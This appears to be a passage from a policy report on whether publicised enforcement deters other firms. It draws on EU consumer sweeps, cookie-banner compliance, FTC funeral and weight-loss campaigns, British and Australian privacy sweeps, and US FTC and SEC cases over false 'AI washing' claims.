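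A letter can influence other firms only if they hear about it and see that it concerns them. In December 2025 the FTC wrote to ten companies about possible fake or misleading customer reviews but did not name them, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. A competitor could learn that the FTC was looking at reviews, but not whether the recipients were similar firms. On the same day, the FTC announced an order clearing an AI company of responsibility for fake reviews, despite an earlier settlement (DLA Piper, 2025). An AI company that read both announcements might have concluded that its risk had fallen.

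Cookie banners provide the best recent evidence from an online market. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. They judged compliance by whether a banner offered a "reject all" button. Compliance rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024, and was higher in countries whose privacy regulators issued more guidance and took more action.

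Some of this probably came from penalties against others. In December 2021 the French regulator fined Google and Meta because their banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. Google then changed its banner across the European Union, and Meta made similar changes outside France. But Google and Meta were the companies fined, and for other websites Dimova and colleagues have only a correlation. Countries with active regulators may also have citizens who care more about privacy. One of the researchers works for the French regulator. Also, a website can display a button without respecting the visitor's choice.

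The companies that supply ready-made cookie banners to many websites hardly reacted to the regulators. Among websites using one popular supplier, Cookiebot, 55% of pages had a reject button, compared with 13% for a rival. Website owners chose to make most of the improvements themselves.

### Whether AI companies would react

The workplaces and mills that improved could see that the offender was a firm like themselves. They also had reason to expect the regulator to act again and could recognise the breach in their own operations. AI companies vary widely in how far they meet these conditions.

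The few large AI developers watch one another closely, and a penalty against one would be international news. Thousands of smaller companies sell AI for narrow purposes, such as tutoring children or screening job applicants. The maker of a tutoring app may never hear about a penalty against a hiring tool, or may consider it irrelevant even if both products have the same fault. Published totals don't help, because a company that reads that China's regulator dealt with 14,000 AI products cannot tell whether any of them resembled its own.

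Small sellers also have less reason to think that they will be next. When a regulator fines one of nine mills, the other eight can see a real risk, but if it fines nine of 10,000 AI sellers, each seller's chance of a fine is still below 0.1%. OSHA's press releases worked despite a low risk of inspection, but only where workers could put pressure on employers. Employees of large AI developers may be able to do the same, and Johnson told the American Economic Association that workers at Google were already using social media to publicise bad practices. A two-person company has no such employees, and while its business customers might ask questions after reading about a case, people who download a cheap app probably won't.

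Companies can recognise some publicised breaches in their own work more easily than others. A missing label on an AI-generated image is as easy to spot as a missing physical guardrail. If the case concerns a chatbot that gave a child dangerous advice, another company would have to test its own chatbot for the same problem. The regulator can help by describing exactly what went wrong and how it found out. Managers seem to take in the offence better than the penalty. In the telephone survey, 97% of those who could describe a case remembered the offence and 83% remembered the penalty.

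Firms may also fix problems other than the publicised breach. Near workplaces just above OSHA's threshold, violations of the standards that the penalised firm had broken were 25% lower, and violations of all other standards were 15% lower. A case about missing labels might therefore lead an AI company to check its age controls too, if it has the staff to do so.

In the telephone survey, firms with at least 100 employees were more likely than smaller ones to have acted on news of a penalty, although Gunningham and colleagues found that small and medium-sized firms worried far more about deterrence than large ones did. A small firm may fear a fine but have nobody whose job is to follow penalties against other companies.

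Many small sellers build their products on a large developer's model, so a penalty that made the developer change its default settings could improve thousands of products at once. The case of cookie banner suppliers shows that such changes don't happen automatically. The suppliers may have had little reason to change, because the duty to obtain valid consent fell on the websites. To reach small AI sellers this way, a regulator would probably need some power over the developer.

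But publicity could do more in AI than the telephone survey suggests. The managers in that survey had lived with serious environmental enforcement for more than 25 years, and Thornton and colleagues think that publicised penalties may matter more when a program is new. Many AI sellers have never seen a regulator punish a company like theirs. A maker of tutoring software could learn something new from the first such case, especially if the regulator sent the announcement to the publications that schools and tutors read.

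## Before-and-after counts from consumer and privacy sweeps

European consumer authorities have swept a series of online markets since 2007. In many of these sweeps, they counted how many websites broke the law at first and how many still did some months later. The counts cover thousands of firms, but nobody kept a matching count for similar websites that the authorities left alone. The counts are therefore better evidence of how firms respond to contact from a regulator than of whether other firms take notice.

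### How an EU sweep runs

Each year the European Commission invites national authorities to agree on a topic, helps them draft a common questionnaire and adds up the answers, according to its *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities under Regulation* (2024). Participation is voluntary, but almost all authorities join the main annual sweep. Officials in every participating country then screen websites in the same market at the same time. They verify suspected breaches and ask the traders to correct them. If a trader is based in another country, they pass the case to the authority there. A trader that does nothing may face legal proceedings under national law.

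Nothing in this procedure gives traders notice of the checks, so the counts say little about the value of announcing a sweep in advance.

The sweep of Black Friday discounts ran from 3 November to 5 December 2025 (Chronicle.lu, 2026), and the authorities used software that can follow prices over time. A shop in the EU that advertises a discount must show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days, which an official can't check by looking at the page only on the day of the sale. In a similar check in 2022, the Commission's tool exposed a shop that had sold a product for €19.48 until the day before Black Friday, then raised the price to €21.66 and advertised a 24% discount from a supposed earlier price of €28.81.

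The Commission published the 2025 results in March 2026. Of 314 traders, 30% calculated their discounts from the wrong price (European Commission, *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online*, 2026). The authorities needed more information in another 30% of cases, and only 40% of traders fully complied (European Commission, *Sweeps*), so the true breach rate for the discount rule could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. About one in seven traders tried to add optional items to customers' baskets without clearly asking, and one in ten revealed unavoidable fees only late in the purchase.

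### How many traders corrected their websites

For several earlier sweeps, the authorities also counted how many websites were corrected. The table starts with the 2009 sweep of electronics shops. The consumer credit figures come from ECC-Net Italia's *Buying consumer credit on line*, those for digital content from Out-Law's *Sweep reveals improvements in websites' consumer protection compliance*, and the rest from the Commission. The last column gives the percentage of websites in breach whose owners corrected them.

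| Sweep | Websites checked | Compliant at first | Compliant after follow-up | Breaching sites corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic goods, 2009 | 369 | 44% | 84% | 71% |
| Consumer credit, 2011 | 565 | 30% | Over 75% | At least 64% |
| Digital games, books, videos and music, 2012 | 330 | 48% | About 80% | 67% |
| Travel, 2013 | About 550 | 31% | 62% | 45% |
| Guarantees on electronics, 2014 | 437 | 46% | 82% | 67% |
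| Information before purchase, 2015 | 697 | 37% | 88% | 81% |
| Prices and discounts, 2018 | 560 | About 40% | Not given | 83% of confirmed breaches |

The compliance rate after follow-up makes the sweeps look more effective than they were, because it includes websites that had obeyed the law all along. In the 2014 sweep, authorities found 235 websites that did not properly tell customers about their right to a free repair or replacement. According to the European Commission's *Better application of EU guarantees in online shopping of electronics* (2015), the owners corrected 157 of these websites, or two-thirds, whereas the compliance rate in the headline was 82%.

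The 82% also assumes that the other 202 websites, which passed the first check, were still compliant months later. It is those 202 plus the 157 corrected ones, divided by 437, so a rate calculated this way can only go up after the first check. If 20 of the 202 had meanwhile dropped their notices, the real rate would have been 78%.

Travel websites did worst, with owners having corrected 173 of 382 websites in breach by April 2014, according to the European Commission's *Co-ordinated enforcement action leads to greater compliance with Consumer Rights on travel* (2014). The other 209 were still in proceedings, although 52 of their owners had promised to make changes. Three of the sweeps in the table started above 40% compliance, and the travel sites had reached only 62% at the last count, so the European Commission's *Assessing the effectiveness of Regulation (EC) N° 2006/2004* (2016) is too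 generous when it sums up the sweeps as having raised compliance from 20–40% to above 80% after a year.

The European Commission's *Previous sweeps* gives inconsistent figures for 2015. It reports breaches on 436 of 743 websites and gives this as 63%, but 436 is only 59% of 743. The right denominator is almost certainly 697, the number of websites in Ecommerce News' *63% ecommerce websites breach consumer rights*, because 436 is 63% of 697. That total also fits the result after follow-up. Owners corrected 353 websites, and the remaining 83 are 12% of 697, which matches the 88% compliance rate in the European Commission's *Application of Directive 2011/83/EU on consumer rights* (2017). The authorities may have begun checking 743 websites and been unable to reach a finding on 46 of them.

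First-round results can overstate how many firms break the law. In 2018, officials saw irregularities on around 60% of 560 websites, or roughly 336, and further investigation confirmed breaches on 218. Some of the other cases may have remained open, but a regulator that published only the first figure might have accused more than a hundred law-abiding traders. This risk is probably greater with AI products, because a chatbot's answer is harder to judge than a price.

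### Why most of them complied

Most of these breaches were easy to fix. A shop that had failed to mention the 14-day right to return goods could add a paragraph to its website, and it had little reason to remove it later. Once an authority had written to the shop, it also had to expect another check.

Some companies probably also broke the rules because they didn't know them. In 2015 the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority checked 12 major clothing and footwear shops, including Zalando and H&M, and found faults at ten of them (*Deficiencies in online stores selling clothing and footwear*). Companies of that size have lawyers and were unlikely to risk a dispute with a regulator to avoid publishing a returns form. They had mostly corrected the faults by the time the authority reported its results.

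Some of the improvement would have come without the sweep, because the law that the authorities checked in 2015 was new. According to a later evaluation by the European Commission, more than half of the member states missed its June 2014 start date, and it was in force everywhere only from the end of that year. Many shops were probably still adapting their websites when the sweep began.

An AI company that doesn't tell users they are talking to a chatbot is in much the same position as those shops, because it could fix the problem by adding one sentence to the screen. Two-thirds or more of such companies might well comply after a letter. The European counts are a poor guide to how a company would respond if the regulator asked it to retrain a model or block answers its customers want.

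### Why the next sweep still finds breaches

Later sweeps have continued to find many breaches, although they should have found fewer if earlier sweeps had strongly affected firms that the authorities did not contact.

| Sweep | Checked | Result of the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Price comparison and travel booking, 2016 | 352 websites | 67% showed unreliable prices |
| Telecoms and digital services, 2017 | 207 websites | 79% failed |
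| Delivery and returns, 2019 | 481 websites | 67% possibly in breach |
| Consumer reviews, 2021 | 223 websites | 55% potentially in breach |
| Manipulative design, 2022 | 399 websites | 37% potentially in breach |
| Influencers, 2023 | 576 influencers | 80% did not consistently disclose advertising |
| Second-hand goods, 2024 | 356 traders | 52% marked for further investigation |
| Discounts and prices, 2025 | 314 traders | 30% broke the discount rule, 30% unclear |

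These rates can't show a trend because the authorities checked different rules each time. The choice of checklist can also greatly change the result. The 2022 sweep looked for three kinds of "dark patterns", designs that push customers into choices against their interests, and found them on 37% of websites. A Commission study that looked for more kinds found at least one on 97% of the 75 most popular websites and apps, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2024).

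Authorities also tend to choose topics where they expect trouble. They decided to sweep for dark patterns after seeing that study's results. If sweeps had made most of online retail more honest, but authorities moved on each year to an area that was still bad, they would keep reporting high breach rates. A separate screening of 2,682 online shops in five sectors, carried out for the Commission in 2014, found an average breach rate of 37%. The 2013 and 2015 sweeps found rates of 69% and 63%, though they asked different questions.

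Cases where authorities returned to the same market or rule are more useful. Electronics shops had a breach rate of 55% in 2009, when authorities marked 203 of 369 websites for investigation (European Commission, 2009), and 54% in 2014. But the second sweep mainly checked guarantees, so a shop that had corrected its practices after the first could still fail.

Websites selling consumer credit appear to have improved more. In 2011, 70% failed the first check, compared with 36% in 2021. But the 2021 sweep covered only 118 websites, down from 565, and about half as many countries. In the ten years between the sweeps, weaker lenders could also have left the market, and the remaining ones could have learned the rules in ways unrelated to the first sweep.

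Several sweeps looked at the right to return goods. Information about it was missing or unclear on 63% of websites in 2015, and 29% failed to explain it accurately in 2018. Among sellers of second-hand goods in 2024, 40% did not explain it clearly. Mainstream shops may have learned the rule while sellers in a newer market had not. If so, a regulator has less reason to expect that a sweep of AI tutors will also change AI hiring tools.

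The discount sweeps come closest to a repeated test. Using the same price-tracking software, authorities found breaches at 43% of websites in 2022 and at over 70% of shops in 2023. They followed about 90 products per website in 2022 and no more than about 56 per shop in 2023. Because a single wrong discount was enough for a shop to fail in 2023, checking fewer products should have lowered the failure rate. But more countries took part in 2023, and the samples were different. The 30% figure for 2025 may reflect an improvement, or only the cases that officials could not settle.

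None of this disproves general deterrence, but a strong effect ought to have shown up somewhere by now. There are good reasons to expect a weak one. Between 2007 and early 2016 the authorities screened just over 4,500 websites, about 500 a year. In a market of 100,000 online shops, each shop would have a 0.5% chance of being checked in any year. The Commission also mostly publishes totals, from which a shop owner can learn far less about his own risk than the paper mills learned from a neighbor's fine.

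In its 2024 report, the Commission lists a "lack of deterrence" among the shortcomings of the European system and links it to the absence of straightforward fines. It also says that a coordinated action against five large car rental companies increased compliance across the whole sector. But in 2022, authorities checked 78 websites that broker car rentals and found that 55% did not comply. Both statements may be true if the sector is defined narrowly to include only rental companies, in which case the improvement did not extend to brokers.

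Authorities like sweeps because they take little time and reveal breaches that officials would otherwise have missed. Some have told the Commission that follow-up should be more systematic. The Commission's summaries of the sweeps from 2021 to 2025 give breach rates, and sometimes the number of traders marked for investigation, but not how many made corrections. Since most corrections seem to result from contact with individual traders, the recent sweeps may be achieving less than the older ones, and the published figures would not show it.

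### Whether corrections last

The European counts stop after about a year at most, and few regulators go back later. The Dutch consumer and competition authority, ACM, did in November 2015, when it rechecked more than 40 companies that had changed their practices after it contacted them during the previous 18 months. ACM reported that virtually all still complied, but two gyms and a home security company had gone back to breaking the rules. They had made it hard for customers to cancel subscriptions, or had renewed them automatically for another year.

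The relapse rate of about 7% is far better than the result for the Chinese coal plants, which lost more than half of their improvement. The three gyms that relapsed had a continuing reason to do so, because gyms earn money every month from members who can't leave. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit the theory that firms abandon corrections that keep costing them money.

Customers could also keep reporting the Dutch companies to ACM, which had found them through complaints on its consumer website. A customer who can't get out of a gym contract is likely to complain again. When the three companies relapsed, ACM threatened them with penalties that would grow until they complied, and they changed their practices a second time. ACM board member Anita Vegter concluded that the approach worked but that follow-up checks were needed "to keep them in line".

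ACM contacted these companies one by one, so the recheck is evidence on individual warnings, not on a publicised campaign. It also leaves out companies that never complied. Some other Dutch firms had evidently not changed their practices. In September and October 2016, ACM fined nine online stores a total of €1.09 million over refunds and cancelled orders, according to Osborne Clarke's *E-commerce 'sweep'* (2016).

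### Forty years of checking funeral homes

The FTC has checked American funeral homes' compliance with a simple disclosure rule over a much longer period. Since 1984, the Funeral Rule has required funeral homes to give customers price information so that families can compare offers. Investigators posing as customers visit homes in a few states at a time. The FTC reported that in one round covering nine states, 31 of 133 homes (23%) failed to disclose prices as the rule requires.

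In 2023 the FTC checked funeral providers by phone for the first time. Staff called 278 providers chosen at random from large, medium-sized and small urban areas, according to the Funeral Consumers Alliance's *FTC Staff Issues Report on Undercover Funeral Rule Phone Sweep* (2024). KSL's *Government warns funeral homes to stop misleading bereaved customers about pricing* reported that on 38 calls the provider refused to answer questions about prices or gave inconsistent prices for identical services. The FTC sent warning letters to 39 homes, about one in seven of those called, and published advice for the rest.

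Answering a question on the phone and handing over a price list are different duties, so the fall from 23% to 14% is not evidence of progress. The two figures do show that, after decades of undercover checks, a substantial minority of funeral homes still broke a well-known rule that costs little to follow. The risk of a check is very low. The United States has around 19,000 funeral homes, so a round of 133 visits reaches fewer than one in a hundred, and the trade association NFDA remarked that the FTC had announced only one round of in-person results since the pandemic. The penalty for a first failure is also mild, since a home caught on an in-person visit can usually enter a training program instead of facing a lawsuit. A funeral director who thinks only about money therefore has little reason to comply before being caught.

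The phone sweep, however, was better designed than most. The FTC chose the funeral homes at random, so the results apply to funeral homes in those areas generally, not just those that had attracted complaints. If the FTC repeated the calls with a new random sample and the same questions, it could measure whether the whole trade had improved. A regulator could test AI customer-service bots the same way at little cost.

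### Weight-loss claims before and after a campaign

The FTC measured a whole market before and after a campaign against false weight-loss advertising. It identified seven claims that could not be true of any pill or cream, such as that users would lose two pounds a week for a month without dieting or exercise. In December 2003 it published the list as a guide for newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, and urged them to reject advertisements that made these claims. The following year it announced a group of cases against advertisers, called Operation Big Fat Lie.

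In the FTC's surveys, the share of weight-loss advertisements with an obviously false claim fell from almost 50% in 2001 to 15% in 2004. This is the most encouraging before-and-after result on general deterrence, because the surveys sampled advertisements from the whole market, not only from firms the FTC had contacted. The target was also unusually easy to understand, since an advertising manager could check an advertisement against a list of seven claims without a lawyer or laboratory.

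The campaign relied on publishers as well as on advertisers' fear of the FTC. A magazine that rejected a false advertisement stopped it even if the seller was not afraid, and a few hundred publishers are easier to reach than thousands of sellers. App stores could screen AI products in the same way if regulators gave them an equally short list of claims to reject.

The surveys had no comparison group, and other things changed in those years. In 2004, the US government banned ephedra, a popular diet-pill ingredient, which removed some of the most heavily advertised products. Sellers could also have replaced impossible claims with merely unproven ones, which would have appeared as an improvement in a count of the seven claims. The problem also persisted, and in January 2014 the FTC updated its guide to the media and announced more weight-loss cases.

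### Cookies in Britain and privacy policies in Australia

Two privacy regulators have told firms more about upcoming enforcement than the European consumer authorities did. In November 2023 Britain's ICO warned 53 of the country's 100 most visited websites that their use of advertising cookies appeared to break the law, and gave them 30 days to change. By the end of January 2024, 38 had done so and four more had promised to. The 72% correction rate was close to the rates in the European sweeps. The ICO then announced that it was preparing to write to the next hundred websites, and to the hundred after that.

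The second hundred websites had an unusually clear warning, and many did not act on it. By January 2025, when the ICO extended its review to the 1,000 most visited websites, it had assessed the top 200 and raised concerns with 134. That total includes at least 34 of the second hundred, even if the ICO raised concerns with all of the first hundred, and 81 if it did so with only the original 53.

In January 2025 the ICO announced that it would check each of the other 800 websites, so they could no longer expect to go unchecked. It tested whether each website set advertising cookies before the visitor made a choice or after the visitor refused, and whether refusing was as easy as accepting. These tests would catch at least some of the non-working reject buttons that technical audits have found. In December 2025 the ICO reported that more than 95% of the 1,000 websites met its standards.

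This is the highest compliance rate of any sweep described here, largely because the ICO checked every website in a defined group, told the operators it was doing so, and contacted those whose sites failed. The headline figure combines websites that had always complied, those that changed after the announcement, and those that changed only after their operators received a letter. The results for the second hundred suggest that many were in the last group. The makers of the most popular chatbots are also few enough for a regulator to check them all, so the British review is a more relevant precedent for them than a European sweep of a few hundred shops among many thousands.

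Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, held a smaller sweep, also announced in advance. In December 2025 it said it would review the privacy policies of about 60 businesses in the first week of January 2026. It named six kinds of business that collect personal details face to face, including pharmacies, car dealers, property agents and venues that scan visitors' identity cards. It also listed what the policies had to contain and warned that a business without a compliant policy could face a penalty of up to A$66,000.

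The notice gave businesses several weeks to rewrite a document that a lawyer can draft in a day. That was a fair chance to comply, but it also made cosmetic compliance easy. A car dealer could publish an excellent privacy policy and still keep copies of every customer's driving licence in an unlocked drawer, and a review of policies wouldn't detect the problem.

The Australian sweep would still be simple to evaluate, because privacy policies are public and web archives keep old versions. A researcher could compare the policies of pharmacies and car dealers in November, before the announcement, with those online in January and again a year later. The researcher could do the same for hairdressers and hotels, which the regulator did not name. The regulator planned to review only about 60 businesses, so most of any improvement among the thousands of others in the named trades would come from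 general deterrence.

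## The US record on false claims about AI

The privacy regulators in Britain and Australia told firms what they would check and roughly when. In the main American effort on AI, two federal agencies have instead brought a series of cases over what companies say their AI can do, and in September 2024 the FTC announced five of these cases under one name. Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for false or unsupported claims about using AI or about what an AI product can do.

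### The law behind the cases

Neither agency needs a statute about AI. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The seller must also have evidence for a factual claim when making it, so a company that guesses correctly has still broken the law. In the DoNotPay case, the FTC (2025) asked for "competent and reliable evidence" that meets the standards of the relevant field. A company that wants to advertise its chatbot as equal to a lawyer must therefore compare the two first.

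The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, relies on long-standing laws against fraud. A company may not mislead investors about facts that matter to them, and an investment adviser must be able to back up the factual claims in its advertising. A start-up that falsely tells its customers and investors that its software works without human help can get into trouble with both agencies.

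The FTC has trouble making companies pay. It generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the power it had mainly used to win consumer refunds does not cover such breaches. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks Congress to restore that power. For now, if an AI company refuses to settle, the FTC may have to win an order in its own administrative court and then sue for the money in federal court, as DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains. The FTC has a more direct route when the company has also broken one of its specific rules, such as those on telemarketing or selling business opportunities.

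### Five cases under one name

In February 2023 the FTC published general guidance warning companies not to hype AI products with claims they couldn't back up, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles With DoNotPay as Part of AI Enforcement Operation* (2024). Nineteen months later it announced Operation AI Comply. The FTC said it was checking whether products "actually use AI as advertised" and work as promised, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024). It was also looking for AI tools that were used for fraud or had discriminatory effects.

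Two of the five companies sold software. DoNotPay told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer". It also offered to check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address, and said this could save the business $125,000 in legal fees. According to the FTC, the website check did not work, and DoNotPay had employed no attorneys.

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. A subscriber typed in a few words and got back a detailed review that included information the subscriber had never supplied. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews.

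The other three companies sold online shops that they said would use AI to earn money for their buyers. Ascend Ecom charged tens of thousands of dollars to open shops on sites such as Amazon and promised a five-figure monthly income by the second year. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and ready-made shops for up to $35,000. FBA Machine promised a "7-figure business" without risk. Its owner first ran the scheme as Passive Scaling and renamed it in 2023, after customers demanded refunds and sued.

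| Company | What it sold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" subscription | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers and a ban on unsupported claims |
| Ascend Ecom | Online shops | Ban on selling business opportunities and a $25 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Training and online shops | The same ban and a $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended |
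| FBA Machine | Online shops | The same ban and a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Rytr | Writing assistant | Ban on selling a review generator, which the FTC cancelled a year later |

The three judgments total $50.5 million, but the defendants will pay less because they don't have that much. They must hand over what they have left, such as bank accounts and the proceeds of property sales in the Ascend case, and rental properties and luxury watches in the Ecommerce Empire Builders case. If they lied about their finances, they will owe the full amount. Other sellers can therefore learn little from the headline figures about what they might have to pay for a similar scheme.

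The storefront cases are also weak evidence about AI companies in general. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff called them "oldies but not-so-goodies" because the agency had pursued such schemes long before sellers began mentioning AI. People who plan to take customers' money and disappear are unlikely to read guidance on advertising. DoNotPay had a product, paying subscribers and a reputation to protect, so other software companies could more easily see themselves in its position.

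The FTC did not mention Operation AI Comply when it announced DoNotPay's final order, the three storefront settlements and the end of the Rytr order. This may have weakened any effect of announcing the cases together, because a manager who missed the September 2024 announcement would have read about five unrelated companies over the next fifteen months.

### Why the FTC cancelled the Rytr order

The commissioners approved the other four cases unanimously but split 3–2 on Rytr. One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. It was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

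The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that Rytr never broke the law. The original complaint accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive others. The FTC accepts that a supplier can be liable for this in three situations: when it provides the deceptive marketing material itself, when its product is inherently deceptive, or when it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC now considers that none of these applied to Rytr, because its tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit, and the complaint had not alleged that anybody published a false review.

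The complaint also alleged that the service was unfair. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. The order says the complaint showed no such injury and ignored the benefits. Ferguson argued in his dissent that the complaint's reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

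The comparison with pencils is not entirely convincing, because a pencil doesn't make up the details of a hotel stay. It is also hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate tens of thousands of reviews, so Rytr might well have had reason to know that some customers were using its tool dishonestly. But the complaint had not made that case, and a stronger complaint might have been harder to undo.

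The Rytr order was the only one of the five that restricted what an AI product could do. The DoNotPay order covers advertising, and the storefront orders mainly bar certain people from a line of business. FTC orders of this type normally last 20 years, but Rytr's lasted about one. A competitor that had removed its own review generator in 2024 as a precaution would have lost a year's income from it by the time Rytr was allowed to sell one again.

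Despite the reversal, the order says that the FTC will continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cites the DoNotPay case as an example. The agency also sent its warning letters about fake reviews roughly half an hour after announcing the Rytr decision, and Reed Smith took them as a sign that it was still interested in the subject.

### The cases that followed

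In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the FTC announced a $1 million settlement with accessiBe. The company had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet the accessibility guidelines for people with disabilities, according to the FTC's *accessiBe Inc* case summary. The FTC's new leadership made the settlement order final in April and brought more cases.

Some of these cases again involved promises of easy income. Click Profit's operators accepted a permanent ban on false claims about earnings and about their use of AI. Growth Cave settled in January 2026, and DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) describes this as another AI-washing case. According to National Law Review's *FTC Settles With Defendants Marketing Allegedly Deceptive Biz Opps* (2026), the FTC alleged that Growth Cave had cost consumers nearly $50 million, and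 the company's co-CEOs must sell assets including a multimillion-dollar house.

Air AI sold business coaching, an "Access Card" for its services and licences to resell those services. In an August 2025 complaint, the FTC (2025) alleged that the company advertised a "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff and told buyers they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars. The March 2026 settlement set a judgment of $18 million, but the operators have to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford more.

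In one case, Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" would pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and use them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the firms had no such tool and collected no voice data. The agency said they instead bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that the agency also said the service would have been illegal even if it had worked. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized a settlement totaling $930,000.

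In this case, the FTC also revived the legal theory it had rejected for Rytr. It accused the two smaller firms of giving Cox the means to deceive its customers by supplying misleading sales material. That is the first of the three situations in the Rytr order, so the theory still applies to companies that write false claims for others to use.

It is mainly commentators who link these later cases to Operation AI Comply. The FTC grouped five cases under that name in 2024 and listed five earlier ones that the operation built on, including one about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. The law firm Benesch treats the Click Profit and Workado cases as a continuation of the operation, and *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) treats the later enforcement as a whole the same way. But the FTC did not mention the operation when it settled with Air AI. Mufarrige,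 who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, doesn't connect Air AI or Workado to it either in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026).

Lawyers also disagree on the number of cases. DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases about AI washing from 2024 to May 2026, while Fleischaker writes that the agency began more than a dozen in 2025 alone. They must be using different definitions, since a case can fit more than one category. Mufarrige, for example, lists Cleo AI, a cash-advance company that agreed to pay $17 million, under both AI enforcement and subscriptions.

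Of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count, seven involved claims to business customers. A company needs the same evidence for its claims whether it sells to consumers or professionals. Many of these buyers were small, though. Cox's customers were local businesses, and the people who bought licences from Air AI hoped to start a business, much like those who bought a shop from Ascend. The shift toward such cases probably matters less for companies that sell AI to banks, which can test a product before they pay for it.

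### The SEC's cases

The SEC started six months before Operation AI Comply, when it settled with two investment advisers on the same day in March 2024. It has since brought cases against start-up founders and a listed company.

| Date | Defendant | Claim that the SEC called false | Penalty or amount at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 |
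| March 2024 | Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| June 2024 | Founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up | Claims about its customers and its AI | Lawsuit over at least $21 million from investors |
| October 2024 | Rimar Capital and two of its leaders | It traded with AI | $310,000 in penalties |
| January 2025 | Presto Automation | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | None |
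| April 2025 | Founder of Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed customers' purchases | Lawsuit over more than $42 million from investors |

According to the SEC's order, Delphia admitted to examiners during an inspection in 2021 that it had never used its clients' data as advertised. The firm then corrected some of its statements but kept making similar claims until 2023. This is a single firm, but it acted as critics of inspections would predict, leaving some of the problems unfixed until the agency brought a case.

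The penalties for the two advisers were small, and Presto paid nothing, partly because it was in financial trouble. Federal prosecutors also charged the founders of Joonko and Nate with crimes, which is a much more serious threat. An executive might risk a $225,000 settlement that the company pays, but is unlikely to risk prison. The FTC can't seek criminal penalties itself, as it explained to a member of the public who wanted one for DoNotPay.

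The SEC's interest has also outlasted the change of government. Fleischaker reports that the agency's unit for cyber and emerging technologies has made false claims about AI a priority. Shareholders are adding to the pressure with lawsuits, including several filed in 2026 against listed companies and their directors.

### Changing the claim and keeping the product

A company can often obey an order about advertising without changing its product. When the FTC invited comments on the DoNotPay settlement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the agency to require disclaimers and an explanation of how the AI works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC refused both requests, saying that requiring the company to have evidence for its claims dealt with the problem without "specifically mandating testing and auditing".

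DoNotPay can satisfy that duty by testing its chatbot against lawyers and improving it until the claim is true. It can also delete the claim and keep selling the same chatbot, which is much quicker. The order still gives past subscribers some protection in that case, because it required DoNotPay to tell them about the limits of its legal features. Deleting the claim may lower new customers' expectations, but it doesn't protect them from bad advice.

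Workado advertised that its software could recognise AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint, internal testing had found only 53.2% accuracy on non-academic text, about the same as chance. Workado faced the same choice. It could build a better detector or tell customers that the current one works only on academic writing. A better detector would help a blogger whose writing is wrongly flagged as AI-generated, while the new wording would help him only if the person accusing him read it.

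Honest advertising can still change what happens to people. A website owner who no longer believes that accessiBe's tool will fix everything might hire a developer who makes the site usable for blind visitors. In the Cox case, the claim was almost all the firms had to sell besides an overpriced list of email addresses.

But a rule against false claims doesn't apply when a company makes no claim. If a chatbot's maker never says the product is safe for children, the FTC can't accuse the company of lying about that. The agency would have to argue that selling the chatbot is unfair in itself, as it did with Rytr, and show a likely injury. The Rite Aid case, which concerned the chain's lack of reasonable safeguards, shows that the agency can act against careless use of AI. The Rytr reversal suggests that the present commission will want much better evidence of harm before it does so again.

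### Companies that nobody charged

The FTC's announcements list orders and payments, while the law firms count cases and advise clients to check their marketing. None of these sources measures whether companies that were not charged made fewer false claims after September 2024, so they do not show how Operation AI Comply affected those companies.

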